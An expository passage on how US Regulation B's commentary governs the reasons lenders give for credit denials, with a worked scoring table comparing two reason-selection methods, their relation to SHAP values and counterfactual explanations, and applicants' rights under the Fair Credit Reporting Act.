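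The official commentary on Regulation B requires less explanation than the German court does. A lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and according to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. But the lender must give the real reasons. If the age of a car was a principal reason, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

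For scoring systems, the commentary accepts two ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who just passed, or those on which she fell furthest below all applicants. The choice can change the answer, as it would for our applicant with these averages:

| Points from | Income | Savings | Cards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our applicant | 40 | 12 | −10 | 42 |
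| Average applicant who just passed | 43 | 18 | −10 | 51 |
| Average of all applicants | 50 | 14 | −10 | 54 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant lost six points on savings and three on income, so the main reason is low savings. Compared with all applicants, she lost ten points on income and two on savings, so the main reason is low income. A notice giving either reason would be lawful and true. For an additive score like this one, the second comparison gives exactly the SHAP values with the average applicant as the baseline.

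The commentary also accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of one of these. SHAP could therefore qualify for a more complicated model, but such a model has no separate points for each factor, so it is unclear how a lender would show the similarity. A counterfactual such as "an income of $48,000 would have been enough" would not replace the list of reasons, because it does not show that income was a principal reason. By the first comparison, income was not the main one.

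*Beyond Explanation* (2026) points out that an applicant given the reason "insufficient credit history" cannot check whether it is accurate or whether the lender treated similar people the same way. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to tell her which bureau supplied it, and she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. She can therefore look for wrong data, the second kind of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend, but she has no general right to see how the lender treated other applicants.

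A loan applicant also has no right to be told why a factor should count. American law partly addresses this by forbidding lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race and religion. But a reason the lender truthfully lists may still be a stand-in for a forbidden one, and an applicant who sees only her own refusal would be unlikely to notice.
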